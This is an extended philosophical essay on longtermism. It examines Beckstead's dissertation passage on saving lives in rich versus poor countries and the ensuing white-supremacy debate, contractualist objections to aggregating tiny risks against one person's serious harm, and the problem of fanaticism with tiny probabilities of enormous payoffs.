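Beckstead's dissertation limits the claim in ways the quotation alone doesn't show. Throughout, "important" refers only to consequences for the world (page 2). On page 9, Beckstead leaves open who is responsible for what, how much the present generation should sacrifice, and how the far future compares with special obligations and issues of justice. He says he has no quick answers to these questions. So someone could accept everything on page 11 and still hold that a rich country owes aid to a poor one it once colonised, and that this obligation takes priority.

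On page 3 he describes his arguments as highly speculative and says he has no great confidence in the dissertation's thesis, that what matters most is humanity's long-run trajectory, though he is convinced that it could well be true. The ranking of countries needs further premises, so he presumably had less confidence in that. He also warns that even if future generations matter most, "maximise predictable benefits to people alive today" may often be better advice than "maximise benefits to future generations". He compares this with a trader who makes more money by following simple rules than by working out the expected return on every trade.

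A critic who omits these limits is being unfair, but the passage is more than a thought experiment. It appears where the introduction explains why the dissertation's question is "practically significant", and Beckstead offers it as an example of a surprising moral conclusion that his argument might support. He clarifies that farm animals have become less important only in comparison with other things, but in this passage he neither says the same about the global poor nor mentions that saving their lives costs far less.

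### The charge of white supremacy

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of longtermism, discussed the passage in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* (2021), whose title refers to Bostrom's remark about past disasters. Torres argued that longtermism favours giving to the rich over giving to people in extreme poverty, and so reinforces racial subordination and white privilege and supports white supremacy.

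Torres was using "white supremacy" as some scholars of race do, for a social system in which white people hold most of the power and wealth and keep the advantages that colonialism gave them. Most people take the term to mean the belief that white people are superior and should dominate everyone else, but such a system can persist without anybody in it believing that. The charge is therefore about the effects of acting on Beckstead's ranking, not his own attitudes to race.

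In this sense, the charge has some merit. If donors moved money from saving lives in Malawi to saving lives in Denmark, they would widen a gap that colonial history helped to create, and most of the people who lost out would not be white. But AlexHT, a commenter in the Forum discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, asked whether the charge would still apply if the poor people were white and the rich people weren't. AlexHT also asked why the health service of any rich country wouldn't count as white supremacist, since it spends money on its own citizens that could have helped poorer people elsewhere.

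To answer AlexHT's first question, Beckstead's ranking follows economic output, so it would put a life in Singapore or Japan above one in Moldova. It overlaps with race because of how wealth happens to be distributed. Health services do favour the rich world on an enormous scale, but a government can say that it has a special duty to its own citizens. Beckstead's claim is meant to be impartial, which may be why it offends people who aren't troubled by hospital budgets. A Malawian can understand why Danes look after Danes, but it is harder to hear that saving a Dane is more important even from an impartial standpoint.

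The label probably hurt Torres's case more than it helped. Readers who took it in the everyday sense thought Torres was calling someone a racist who had given part of his student income to the global poor, and much of the argument that followed was about the word.

In December 2022, an opinion piece in South Africa's Daily Maverick quoted the passage, saying that a longtermist had "declared" it substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal. The piece left out the words in which Beckstead said only that the idea now seemed more plausible to him, though the full sentence would probably not have reassured African readers.

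### The replies of 2021

Belfield (2021) gave a longtermist reply in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. He argued that longtermism does not commit anyone to giving money to rich people. Longtermist donors may well fund scientists or charities in developed countries, but they do so to benefit future generations, much as someone might fund a laboratory to work on a malaria vaccine. Belfield added that most longtermists first wanted to end extreme poverty or factory farming and feel torn about the choice. He also found it ironic to accuse a movement of white supremacy when it speaks for people who have no vote or voice.

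This is a good answer to the claim that longtermists want to enrich the rich, but it doesn't address what Beckstead wrote. Beckstead was comparing two people whose lives someone could save today, and his ranking favours the one in the rich country. A commenter called jtm, who was broadly sympathetic to Belfield, noticed this omission. jtm quoted the passage in full and called it "very objectionable" as written, but asked whether some crucial context was missing.

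Julia_Wise recalled corresponding with Beckstead when he was a graduate student, around the time he would have been writing the dissertation. He was then giving 10% of his stipend to charities working on global poverty. She thought the passage depended heavily on the phrase "other things being equal", because he knew that it was cheaper to save lives in poor countries. His giving suggests that he considered other things so far from equal that the ranking made no difference to where he sent his money.

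The fullest defence came from Sean_o_h, who identified himself as a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He pointed out that Torres was using one paragraph in a 198-page dissertation to condemn a whole field, and said that any body of scholarship could be condemned that way. He had found nothing in the effective altruist or longtermist literature that built on the paragraph. He also applied the argument to the twelfth century, when it might have favoured saving someone in what is now Turkey, then far ahead in science and engineering, over someone in war-torn Britain. The example shows that the reasoning does not inherently favour white people, but it also makes the reasoning look less reliable because, as Sean_o_h noted, the Mongols might then have wiped out the later benefits of saving that person.

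He thought one could reasonably call the passage "thoughtless", coming from a white Western author in this century. He also doubted its conclusion, since inequality may make societies unstable and so have bad ripple effects. Another commenter, who had looked up the passage in the dissertation, thought the context did little to change its meaning.

Torres had also objected to a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. As Sean_o_h summarised it in Belfield's thread, Mogensen observes that total utilitarianism requires people to spread their resources over everyone they can help. Philosophers have usually taken this to mean the world's poor, but if one includes people who will live later, most of the obligation is to them. Sean_o_h complained that Torres read white supremacy into this as well. Beckstead's passage, however, ranks living people against each other, while Mogensen's argument gives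 no reason to save a Dane before a Malawian. It would shift resources from all present people, rich and poor, to future people, and the poor would lose most because donors would otherwise have helped them.

Beckstead's paragraph alone doesn't fairly describe what longtermists believe. Greaves and MacAskill cite him as a forerunner for his main thesis, about humanity's long-term trajectory, and their near-term benchmark is bednets, which save lives in poor countries. But the paragraph does apply his dissertation's central idea, that effects on the far future matter most, to a question people face. So a longtermist who rejects the ranking has to say which step of the argument she rejects.

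In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres made this point against Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who had defended Beckstead in a similar way. Torres approved of Beckstead's donations but called them irrelevant, because the criticism was of an idea, not anyone's conduct. Torres argued that the ranking follows directly from Beckstead's argument, and that a theory has gone seriously wrong if it implies even "in theory" that we should care more about people in rich countries. Torres compared this to a theory that told us to kill babies, with only practical considerations holding us back.

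"Follows directly" is too strong, since the ranking also depends on doubtful claims about innovation. "Care more" isn't quite right either, because Beckstead was talking about the consequences of a rescue. But philosophers do test theories by their implications in imaginary cases, so Torres is entitled to ask about a world in which the empirical claims are true. However, that test counts against almost everyone's views, because any theory that gives weight to consequences will sometimes rank rescues by their consequences. Suppose a boat can reach only one of two drowning strangers, and one of them is carrying the only dose of an antidote that ten other people need. Nearly everyone would save the stranger with the antidote, and would not think that doing so devalued the other.

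Torres needs a reason why the antidote may count and national productivity may not. One plausible reason is that the ten people are identifiable and certain to die without the antidote, whereas the future effects of saving a Danish accountant are tiny, speculative and spread over people who may never exist. Another is that productivity depends heavily on past injustice, so using it as a reason for rescue would let one injustice justify another. These reasons suggest that the total of good and bad consequences isn't all that matters when people decide whom to save, which Beckstead had left open, though neither shows that he was wrong about the total.

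Beckstead does not appear to have answered the charge in public, so others have had to guess what he would say. Torres suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organisation in the movement, should denounce the passage on its website, and said that, as far as Torres knew, it had not. Forum writers were still linking to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* in March 2026.

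### What the difference in cost can do

Julia_Wise's point about cost is the most practical reply. Rich countries have already bought most of their cheap ways of saving lives, so saving another life there costs far more than Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 for bednets. Suppose it costs 1,000 times as much, or $4 million. A donor with $4 million could then save either 1,000 people in a poor country or one person in a rich one.

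Let the direct benefit of saving a life be 1 in both places. Call the ripple effects of a life saved in the poor country *r*, and of one saved in the rich country *R*. The donor does more good in the rich country only if

1 + *R* > 1,000 × (1 + *r*), which means that *R* > 1,000*r* + 999.

So the rich life's effects on the future must be more than 1,000 times as large as the poor one's, not just "substantially" larger.

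Income per person in rich countries is about 60 times what it is in the poorest, at market exchange rates. If ripple effects are proportional to income, the 32,000 years of life from the earlier example shrink to about 530 for a worker in a poor country. Adding the 50 years that each person gains directly gives roughly 32,050 years for the rich life and 580 for the poor one. For $4 million, the donor can save one life in the rich country, producing 32,050 years of life, or 1,000 lives in the poor country, producing 580,000. Donating in the poor country therefore produces about eighteen times as many years of life, even though nearly all the value in both cases comes from ripple effects.

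The reply could still fail if only new frontier technology had lasting effects. Invention is much more concentrated than income, so the ratio might then exceed 1,000. But someone who believed that would have little reason to fund hospitals in rich countries, since most patients there will never invent anything. Paying to train gifted scientists, wherever they were born, would make more sense.

This probably explains why nobody has pointed to a grant or a policy that followed from the passage, even though Beckstead went on to lead the FTX Future Fund, a large longtermist grant-maker, and so had the means to act on the idea. Longtermist money does go mostly to people in rich countries, but donors pay them to do research or influence policy, and would do so even if the researchers' own lives had no ripple effects. In Beckstead's terms, the movement mostly chose the targeted route to a better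 future, whereas page 11 was about the broad one. Torres worries that the global poor lose out when effective altruists turn from poverty to longtermism. They may well lose out, but the cause would be the general argument for putting the far future first rather than the passage on page 11.

### When the cost is the same

Anyone who gives the cost reply accepts the ranking, because the reply favors saving poor people only on the grounds that it costs less. If saving a life cost $4,000 in either country, the rich life in the example would come first by about 55 to one.

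This is unlikely with bednets but common in software. Suppose an AI company has the engineers to fix only one of two faults in its chatbot this year. One seriously harms 1,000 users in the United States, and the other does the same harm to 30,000 users in Kenya. The two repairs cost the same. Most people would fix the Kenyan fault, since it hurts thirty times as many people. But output per person is roughly 40 times higher in the United States. If ripple effects are proportional to output and make up nearly all the value, harm to the 1,000 American users counts as much as harm to 40,000 users in Kenya, so the company should fix the American fault.

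The same reasoning applies within countries. Beckstead says that some people are not productive members of society and that helping them may have limited ripple effects. He then plays this down because, he says, it's often hard to predict who they will be. Yet the passage on page 11 relies on such a prediction, made from national averages. If national averages justify ranking countries, similar averages justify ranking people by age, occupation or postcode. Angela Lipps, who was 50 when the police arrested her, would rank below a 25-year-old engineer with the same false match. Dutch parents already in debt would rank below parents with good careers, even though the debts made the tax authority's demands more damaging.

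This nearly reverses the priorities in AI ethics, where many people give extra weight to the worst off. Faulty systems tend to do the most damage to people with little money and few ways to fight back, who generally also have the lowest output. Their disadvantage would lower their place in a ranking by ripple effects, whereas an egalitarian would treat it as a reason to move them up.

Hospitals have some experience of choosing in this way. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients with kidney failure would get scarce places on dialysis, partly by considering their jobs and their standing in the community. Medical ethicists have treated the committee as a warning ever since. They object less to vaccinating nurses first in an epidemic, because the emergency that makes the vaccine scarce also requires healthy nurses. A longtermist could accept a similar limit, under which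 ripple effects may guide a choice between programmes, such as education and road-building, but not a choice between people who need the same help. Beckstead's dissertation doesn't rule that out, since it leaves questions of justice open. But the limit needs a justification other than expected value, because expected value counts a ripple effect in the same way wherever it starts.

Even a longtermist who rejects any such limit has reason to distrust national output as a guide to how much a person affects the future. The Kenyan workers who label violent and abusive text so that chatbots can learn to avoid it are badly paid and add very little to measured economic output. If longtermists are right that advanced AI could decide humanity's future, some of those workers may have more influence on that future than most accountants in Copenhagen.

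## Can many small chances outweigh one person's serious harm?

A critic can accept every number in the longtermist's calculation, leave ripple effects aside, and still reject the conclusion. She may think it wrong to add up tiny benefits to a great many people and weigh the total against one person's serious harm.

Take a content moderator in Nairobi who views violent material all day so that an AI system can learn to filter it. She will have a permanent psychiatric breakdown unless someone pays for her treatment. The same money would buy AI safety research that gives each of ten billion people a slightly better chance of surviving the century, by one in a hundred million. The expected benefit of the research is

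10¹⁰ people × 10⁻⁸ = 100 lives.

A hundred lives are worth more than one person's health, so anyone who maximises expected value will fund the research. Yet each member of the large group gains very little. Someone with 40 years left to live gains about 13 seconds of life expectancy, roughly the equivalent of avoiding the risk of death from driving five miles, on the road-accident figures that Greaves and MacAskill use. None of the ten billion could decently ask the moderator to suffer a breakdown so that he could have his 13 seconds. The longtermist will point out that there are ten billion of them, but the moderator can reply that their number doesn't make her breakdown any less bad for her, and that nobody else will suffer anything like it if she gets the money.

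### Claims compared one by one

Contractualism is the moral theory that best fits this reply. In the version T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is right if it accords with a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, explains two limits on reasonable objections. People may object only to what a principle would do to them, so nobody can complain merely that total well-being would be lower. Different people's objections also can't be added together, so someone who must choose between two groups compares individual claims in pairs and gives priority to the strongest. A hundred people's headaches therefore never outweigh one person's death, because each of them can object only to a single headache.

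In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran (2025) uses this way of thinking to argue against longtermism. She starts with a driverless train that is about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make the passengers late. Nearly everyone thinks the bystander must stop the train, however many passengers it carries. Curran allows that, with enough passengers, the delay might be the worse outcome overall, but she argues that the bystander still ought to save the man. She can therefore accept everything Greaves and MacAskill say about the value of the far future and still deny that anyone has a duty to put it first.

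A strict ban on adding up claims conflicts with a common judgment. Most people would save ten strangers from paralysis in all four limbs rather than one from death, though death is the worse fate. Many philosophers therefore hold a partially aggregative view, which allows claims to add up only if each is serious enough to be compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can. The moderator's case therefore depends largely on whether a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death is more like paralysis or more like a headache.

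Curran thinks a very small risk of death is like a headache, in that it should not count against saving someone's life. In her main example, a philanthropist can either treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that he must treat the patients. She adapts a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, under which a person's claim does not count against someone else's stronger claim if it would be wrong for that person to put their own claim first. For example, a man who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility has to cross, despite a very small risk that a car will kill him. If he may not put that risk ahead of the child's life, then a third party choosing whom to help should not count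 it against the child either.

The test is appealing, but it considers only one rescuer at a time. If ten billion people each took a one-in-a-hundred-million risk to save the same child, about a hundred of them would die. Each might be right to take the risk if he were the only rescuer, yet nobody would organise a rescue that killed a hundred people to save one child. Contractualists disagree about whether those hundred deaths matter in their own right or whether only the small risk to each rescuer matters.

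### Before and after the outcome

On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an act improves her prospects, given what people know beforehand. On the ex post view, it depends on the harms that would actually occur, including harms to people nobody can yet identify, such as "whoever would die without the vaccine".

Curran's *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022) illustrates the difference between ex ante and ex post judgments with a doctor who has five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Bernard has the strongest claim ex ante, since he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five chance. But his claim is only equal ex post to that of the person who would develop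 the disease, because one of them dies whatever the doctor does.

In the moderator's case, the ex ante view favours her by an enormous margin. On the ex post view, the answer depends on how the danger is spread. If the research would prevent separate accidents, such as errors by medical software in different hospitals, it would almost certainly save many people, about a hundred on average. Each of them has a claim to life that is at least as strong as the moderator's claim to her health, so the ex post view favours the research.

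But the catastrophes that longtermists fear would kill nearly everyone together, so there is no likely outcome in which a hundred people die. The research has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving ten billion people and will otherwise save nobody. Curran argues that we should discount each of those ten billion people's claims for its improbability before comparing it with the moderator's. Each discounted claim is minute, so the moderator's claim is again stronger.

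This is the most original part of Curran's argument, because others had already noticed that ex ante contractualism gives little weight to small risks. Awkwardly, it treats the accidents and the catastrophe very differently, even though both expose each person to the same risk and cause the same expected number of deaths. Curran replies that the donor can offer the moderator different justifications. If he is preventing accidents, he can tell her that about a hundred people would otherwise have died, whereas if he is preventing the catastrophe, he is almost sure that no one would have. That difference is real, but most people who think the two cases differ would say that losing everyone is worse than losing the same expected number in scattered accidents. Curran's view instead gives the catastrophe lower priority.

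A longtermist might reverse the steps, comparing the claims first, as death against a breakdown, and discounting for improbability afterwards. The ten billion claims would then qualify to be added up, and the discounted total would again be a hundred lives. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The flights would save many passengers time but carry a tiny risk that a plane would fall on him. If his claim to life entered the comparison at full strength, no amount of convenience could outweigh it and the flights would have to stop. This seems a good answer, because any workable theory has to allow some tiny risks of death for the sake of ordinary benefits.

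### Named and unnamed victims

Philosophers call someone like the moderator an identified victim. The unknown people whom a safety measure would save are statistical victims. People care more about identified victims, and longtermists can argue that sympathy for the moderator just reflects this bias, which moral theory ought to correct.

The philosopher Johann Frick has tried to show that it is more than a bias. Korbinian Rüger sets out and criticises his argument in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second has a 0.1% chance of failing for each child and otherwise leaves the child healthy. A parent who cared only about her own child would probably choose the second. Because the same reasoning applies to every child, Frick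 thinks a doctor who chooses it can justify the choice to all of them, including those who then die. The ex post view favours the first vaccine, because about a thousand children will die under the second and death is worse than a paralysed leg.

Under the ex ante view that Frick adopts, identified victims usually have priority because a person facing certain death has a stronger claim than a person facing a 3% risk of it, and unnamed people normally face only risks. The moderator's claim is strong because her breakdown is certain, not because we know her name.

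Rüger shows that the ex ante view can also justify sacrificing a victim merely because nobody knows who she is. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of them weaker than the rest. Shooting at the weak box would kill the person inside, while shooting at the other 25 would permanently disfigure the people inside with splinters. When everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist must save her, since disfigurement is a far lesser harm than death. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of dying if the villain shoots it and a 25 in 26 chance of disfigurement if he shoots the others. If the disfigurement is bad enough, every hostage has better prospects when he shoots the weak box, so the ex ante view favors sacrificing Zeta, even though nothing has changed except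 what people know.

This matters for the present victims of AI because most of the people whom reform would protect are statistical victims too. The fourteen wrongful arrests that Yu and Wessler counted amount to about one for every 24 million Americans, over several years. The risk is higher for Black Americans, but still tiny for any one person. On a strict ex ante view, a donor who could save one dying patient should do that rather than campaign for limits on police use of face recognition. The ex post view supports the campaign more strongly. False matches happen independently, so tighter rules would very probably spare somebody months in jail, and that person has a serious claim even though nobody knows who she is. A critic who wants to protect future victims like Angela Lipps has good reason to prefer the ex post view, or to allow some adding up of small claims.

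Some philosophers have sought a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes that people's objections should reflect both the harms that occur and the risks they live under. Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives priority to standpoints that definitely belong to someone over those that may turn out to belong to no one. On this view the moderator takes priority over "whoever would die in the catastrophe", because there may never be such a person. Zameska thinks this gives the preference for identified victims a contractualist basis. It at least shows how someone could hold that preference without simply being swayed by knowing who the victim is.

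### The cost to public health

The strongest objection to Curran is that her argument seems to forbid many sensible government policies. She raises it herself with the example of a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a nearby city. An engineering project could make the city safe, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money would otherwise cure one man, Donald, of a fatal illness. Most people think the government may protect the city, and probably that it must, but a contractualist who compares claims one by one has to save Donald.

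Curran argues that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection even if it can't justify each project, because across many disasters it can expect to save somebody. With risks as low as 0.05%, it would need about 1,400 projects for an even chance of saving anyone, so the programme would have to include likelier disasters such as floods. Curran admits that strict contractualism still struggles to justify a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, since a claim discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's. She suggests relaxing the ban on adding up claims when they are this close in strength. Judging programmes as a whole could also justify a useless project because it is part of a successful programme.

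She also suggests that the chances are low for different reasons. Engineers know how to build houses that withstand earthquakes. They don't know when the next earthquake will come, but over a long enough period one probably will, and the houses will then save lives. She thinks the main doubt about AI safety and similar work is whether it helps at all, and that waiting longer doesn't remove that doubt.

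This distinction is reasonable for research that aims to affect people thousands of years from now, but it is less convincing for AI if dangerous systems could arrive within decades. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and that a worldwide effort could halve it. Each person's chance of survival would rise by five percentage points, which is more than many ordinary medicines offer, so each person's claim to help would no longer be minute. One donor's contribution would still change the risk by very little, so the verdict depends on whether one assesses the donation or the whole effort. It also depends on the size of the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.1%, even an effort that removed all the danger would improve each person's chances by only one in a thousand.

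Health officials have faced the same conflict over AIDS. Treatment saved identified patients, but spending the money on prevention could have saved more lives. Frick examines this dispute in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. His general contractualist argument gives priority to the person facing the graver risk, which supports treatment. Rüger describes Frick's example of a trapped miner whose rescue would cost as much as making the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives in expectation, but Frick would rescue the trapped man. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20. Frick thinks that at some such number contractualism "goes too far" and concern for everyone's well-being should override it.

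This concession is sensible, but it weakens the objection, because with a hundred expected lives at stake, Frick himself might fund the research and leave the moderator untreated. Karri Heikkinen (2022) runs into the same difficulty in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. His donor can give cash to about a thousand very poor households in Uganda or pay for AI safety research, and he thinks she should give the cash. But he stipulates in a footnote that the research is better in expected value without being overwhelmingly better, while a strong longtermist claims that it is overwhelmingly better. Anyone who lets large enough numbers override individual claims needs some other reason to resist the strong longtermist, such as distrust of the tiny probability behind the expected lives.

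Curran thinks a plausible theory should not let the man on the track die so that passengers arrive on time, but should still permit a society to guard against catastrophe. She suspects that no consistent theory may be able to do both.

### Do very high stakes create a duty?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if people don't always have to do what is best, they ought to choose an option close to the best when a very large amount of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint forbids the option, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They think the most important decisions people now face meet these conditions. If the options close to the best overall are also close to the best for the far future, people ought to choose those.

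The first step looks plausible because ordinary duties give way in emergencies. A person may lie to a murderer to save a friend. In wartime, people give up luxuries and family life and put themselves in danger, and they may be obliged to do so.

Heikkinen argues that these examples are persuasive because of the strength of individual claims, not the size of the total. If a lie saves ten people from a murderer, each of the ten has a much stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. He contrasts this with a case in which leaving one person to die would prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe. With enough nails, the total harm would be enormous, yet most people would still save the person. Whether high stakes create a duty seems to depend on how they are distributed, as contractualists say, and expected value ignores that distribution. The argument from these examples should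 therefore persuade someone who already lets small claims add up, but it gives a strict contractualist no reason to accept adding them.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small claims would rule out duties that people do have. They mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a citizen deciding whether to vote, and people deciding whether to join an important protest or reduce their carbon emissions. Each act makes only a tiny difference to any other individual, but they think there is at least sometimes a duty to do it. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can create duties when nothing weightier competes with them. For example, you may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station.

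Greaves and MacAskill partly concede this in a footnote. They say that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified lives, so the examples may differ in a relevant way from a choice between near-term and far-future spending. This concession is significant because the choice between the moderator and the research has exactly this structure. Their wartime example still has some force against Heikkinen. During the war, Britain diverted doctors and money that could have saved identifiable patients, and few people think that was wrong. But invasion threatened millions of people with a large and likely harm, so a contractualist can agree without giving any weight to one-in-a-hundred-million chances.

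Heikkinen concludes that longtermists would do better to argue against these moral theories than to accommodate them. That is probably right for strong longtermism, but its defenders could then no longer claim that it follows from as wide a range of moral theories.

### What firms and states owe

The moderator may have been wronged by her employer, as well as being someone a donor could help. If the company knew that the work was likely to make her ill and didn't properly protect her, it owes her treatment no matter how much good the money could do elsewhere. A comparison of benefits leaves out this obligation.

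Curran's argument is about beneficence, meaning reasons to do people good, so it doesn't settle what the company owes. Greaves and MacAskill's argument wouldn't excuse the company if it withheld the moderator's treatment and spent the money on safety research, since it applies only to actions that violate no serious constraint. In another footnote, they ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They answer no, because such constraints are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit.

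This limits the charge against longtermist donors. A donor who pays for research instead of the moderator's treatment may be making a mistake, but he did not make the moderator ill and normally does not owe her the money. If Angela Lipps's allegations are true, the city of Fargo has wronged her, not a foundation that funds AI safety. The foundation would be in a different position if its fortune came from the company that harmed her, or if it lobbied to weaken her right to sue.

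AI safety advocates can use the same distinction. A company that builds a system with a real chance of killing everyone puts people in danger without their consent, rather than merely failing to benefit them. They can demand that it stop, much as a town can demand that a factory stop storing explosives beside a school. Curran's island shows that some risks are too small to support such a demand. But if the danger is substantial, the case for strict rules on AI developers doesn't depend on adding up benefits across ten billion people.

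### People who are not yet born

The fact that future people don't exist yet is not enough to show that they can't have claims, though critics sometimes say it is. Derek Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child's injury is as real as if it had happened the next day, and the person who left the glass is to blame for it.

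The non-identity problem complicates the matter. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are later born. Somebody born in 2200 into a damaged but bearable world could not complain that a better policy would have made her life better, because under that policy she would never have existed. Greaves and MacAskill answer that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and policies to prevent it will also change who those people are. If changing who is born removed every duty based on future welfare, governments would have no such duty to those people to fight climate change, which is very hard to believe.

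Their answer doesn't carry over easily to extinction. Later generations would suffer from severe climate change, but after extinction there would be no later generations. Contractualism fits with the person-affecting view that people who never exist lose nothing, since nobody can owe them a justification. Heikkinen grants, for the sake of argument, that bringing a person into existence benefits her, but he thinks escaping extreme poverty is a greater benefit, so a poor person's claim would come first. Either way, the enormous number of possible future lives hardly affects the verdict. The people an AI catastrophe would kill do have claims, and if it came soon, most of them would be people alive today.

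Floris (2026) goes further, arguing that distant future people have rights now, but that these are less stringent than those of present people, other things being equal. This would rule out strong longtermism while leaving room for a moderate kind. It also seems to mean that the child in the wood has a weaker right not to be hurt if she steps on the glass far enough in the future.

Curran's argument avoids that implication. She assumes that future people have the same sort of claims as anyone else, and that their claims on longtermist projects are weak only because the projects are so unlikely to help any one of them. When help is reliable, as in her example of money left in trust, their claims are not weak. If a fund set up today would almost certainly pay for a sick child's medicine in 2300, her argument gives no reason to favor an equally ill patient today over that child.

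## Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Someone who accepts adding up small claims may still object to relying on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). In expectation, the gamble saves a million lives (10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹²), a thousand times as many as the safe option. Yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this worry as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

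Fanaticism is the implication that a tiny chance of a vast enough good beats a certain good that is large but ordinary. It follows from risk neutrality whenever the value of outcomes has no upper limit. The gamble is better if its prize is larger than the certain good divided by the probability of winning. A one-in-a-trillion chance, for example, beats a certain thousand lives if the prize is more than a quadrillion lives. Total utilitarians can't object that no prize is that large, because on their view each extra happy life adds as much value as the last.

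### Pascal and the mugger

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times the amount the next day. Pascal refuses, but he admits that he maximises the expected number of happy days and that 2,000 of them are exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger then claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).

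The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for it, so Pascal's expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may have been to name a probability before he heard the offer. Earlier, when the mugger was promising only money, Pascal thought him much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100. If his confidence that he would get the happy days had fallen as fast as the promise grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him. This is a good way to respond to muggers, but it doesn't remove fanaticism, because in Greaves and MacAskill's example the odds are fixed and nobody is making promises.

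### The devil's tickets

Beckstead thought that giving up fanaticism also had serious drawbacks. He set out the problem in his dissertation and developed it with the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the holder dies that night.

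(The dissertation has a gentler devil, who takes off 0.01% each time. Beckstead put the chance of winning after 10,000 trades at about one in 20,000, but it is really about 37%, which many people would happily accept. The later version repairs this.)

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

A reckless theory is fanatical in the sense used here. Someone who maximises expected years of life would give up a certain 100 more years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of more than 100 trillion years, even though taking that chance would almost certainly mean dying at once.

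On a timid theory, there is a point where no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. For example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives might be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. To show how odd this is, Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it will malfunction and save 999, which is plainly an improvement. She then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 after a malfunction, which is better again. After 1,000 such improvements, a malfunction saves nobody, and the raffle has become a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. The timid theory ranks this no higher than the original raffle.

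On a non-transitive theory, every trade with the devil can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first. Suppose someone with these preferences gives the devil a minute of her life for each trade, then one more minute to get the original ticket back. She ends up with the ticket she started with and about five weeks less to live. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitive theories aside.

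Timidity may appeal to critics of longtermism, and the natural way to get it is to put a ceiling on value, so that a flourishing future can't outweigh everything else. But a ceiling leads to strange choices even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the ceiling. Then a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails is better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

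The ceiling on value may not protect present victims either. If enough life has already flourished in distant galaxies to bring the universe's total value near the ceiling, sparing Angela Lipps six months in jail would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty. It is implausible that good things that happened far away and long ago could make that trivial.

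Recklessness also has a problem with infinite payoffs. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a long enough life to any certain number of years must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever. Any possibility of an infinite good then outranks every finite good, including the prevention of an AI catastrophe. A longtermist who accepts fanaticism in order to rank AI safety above bednets may therefore have to rank prayer, for the chance of eternal life, above AI safety.

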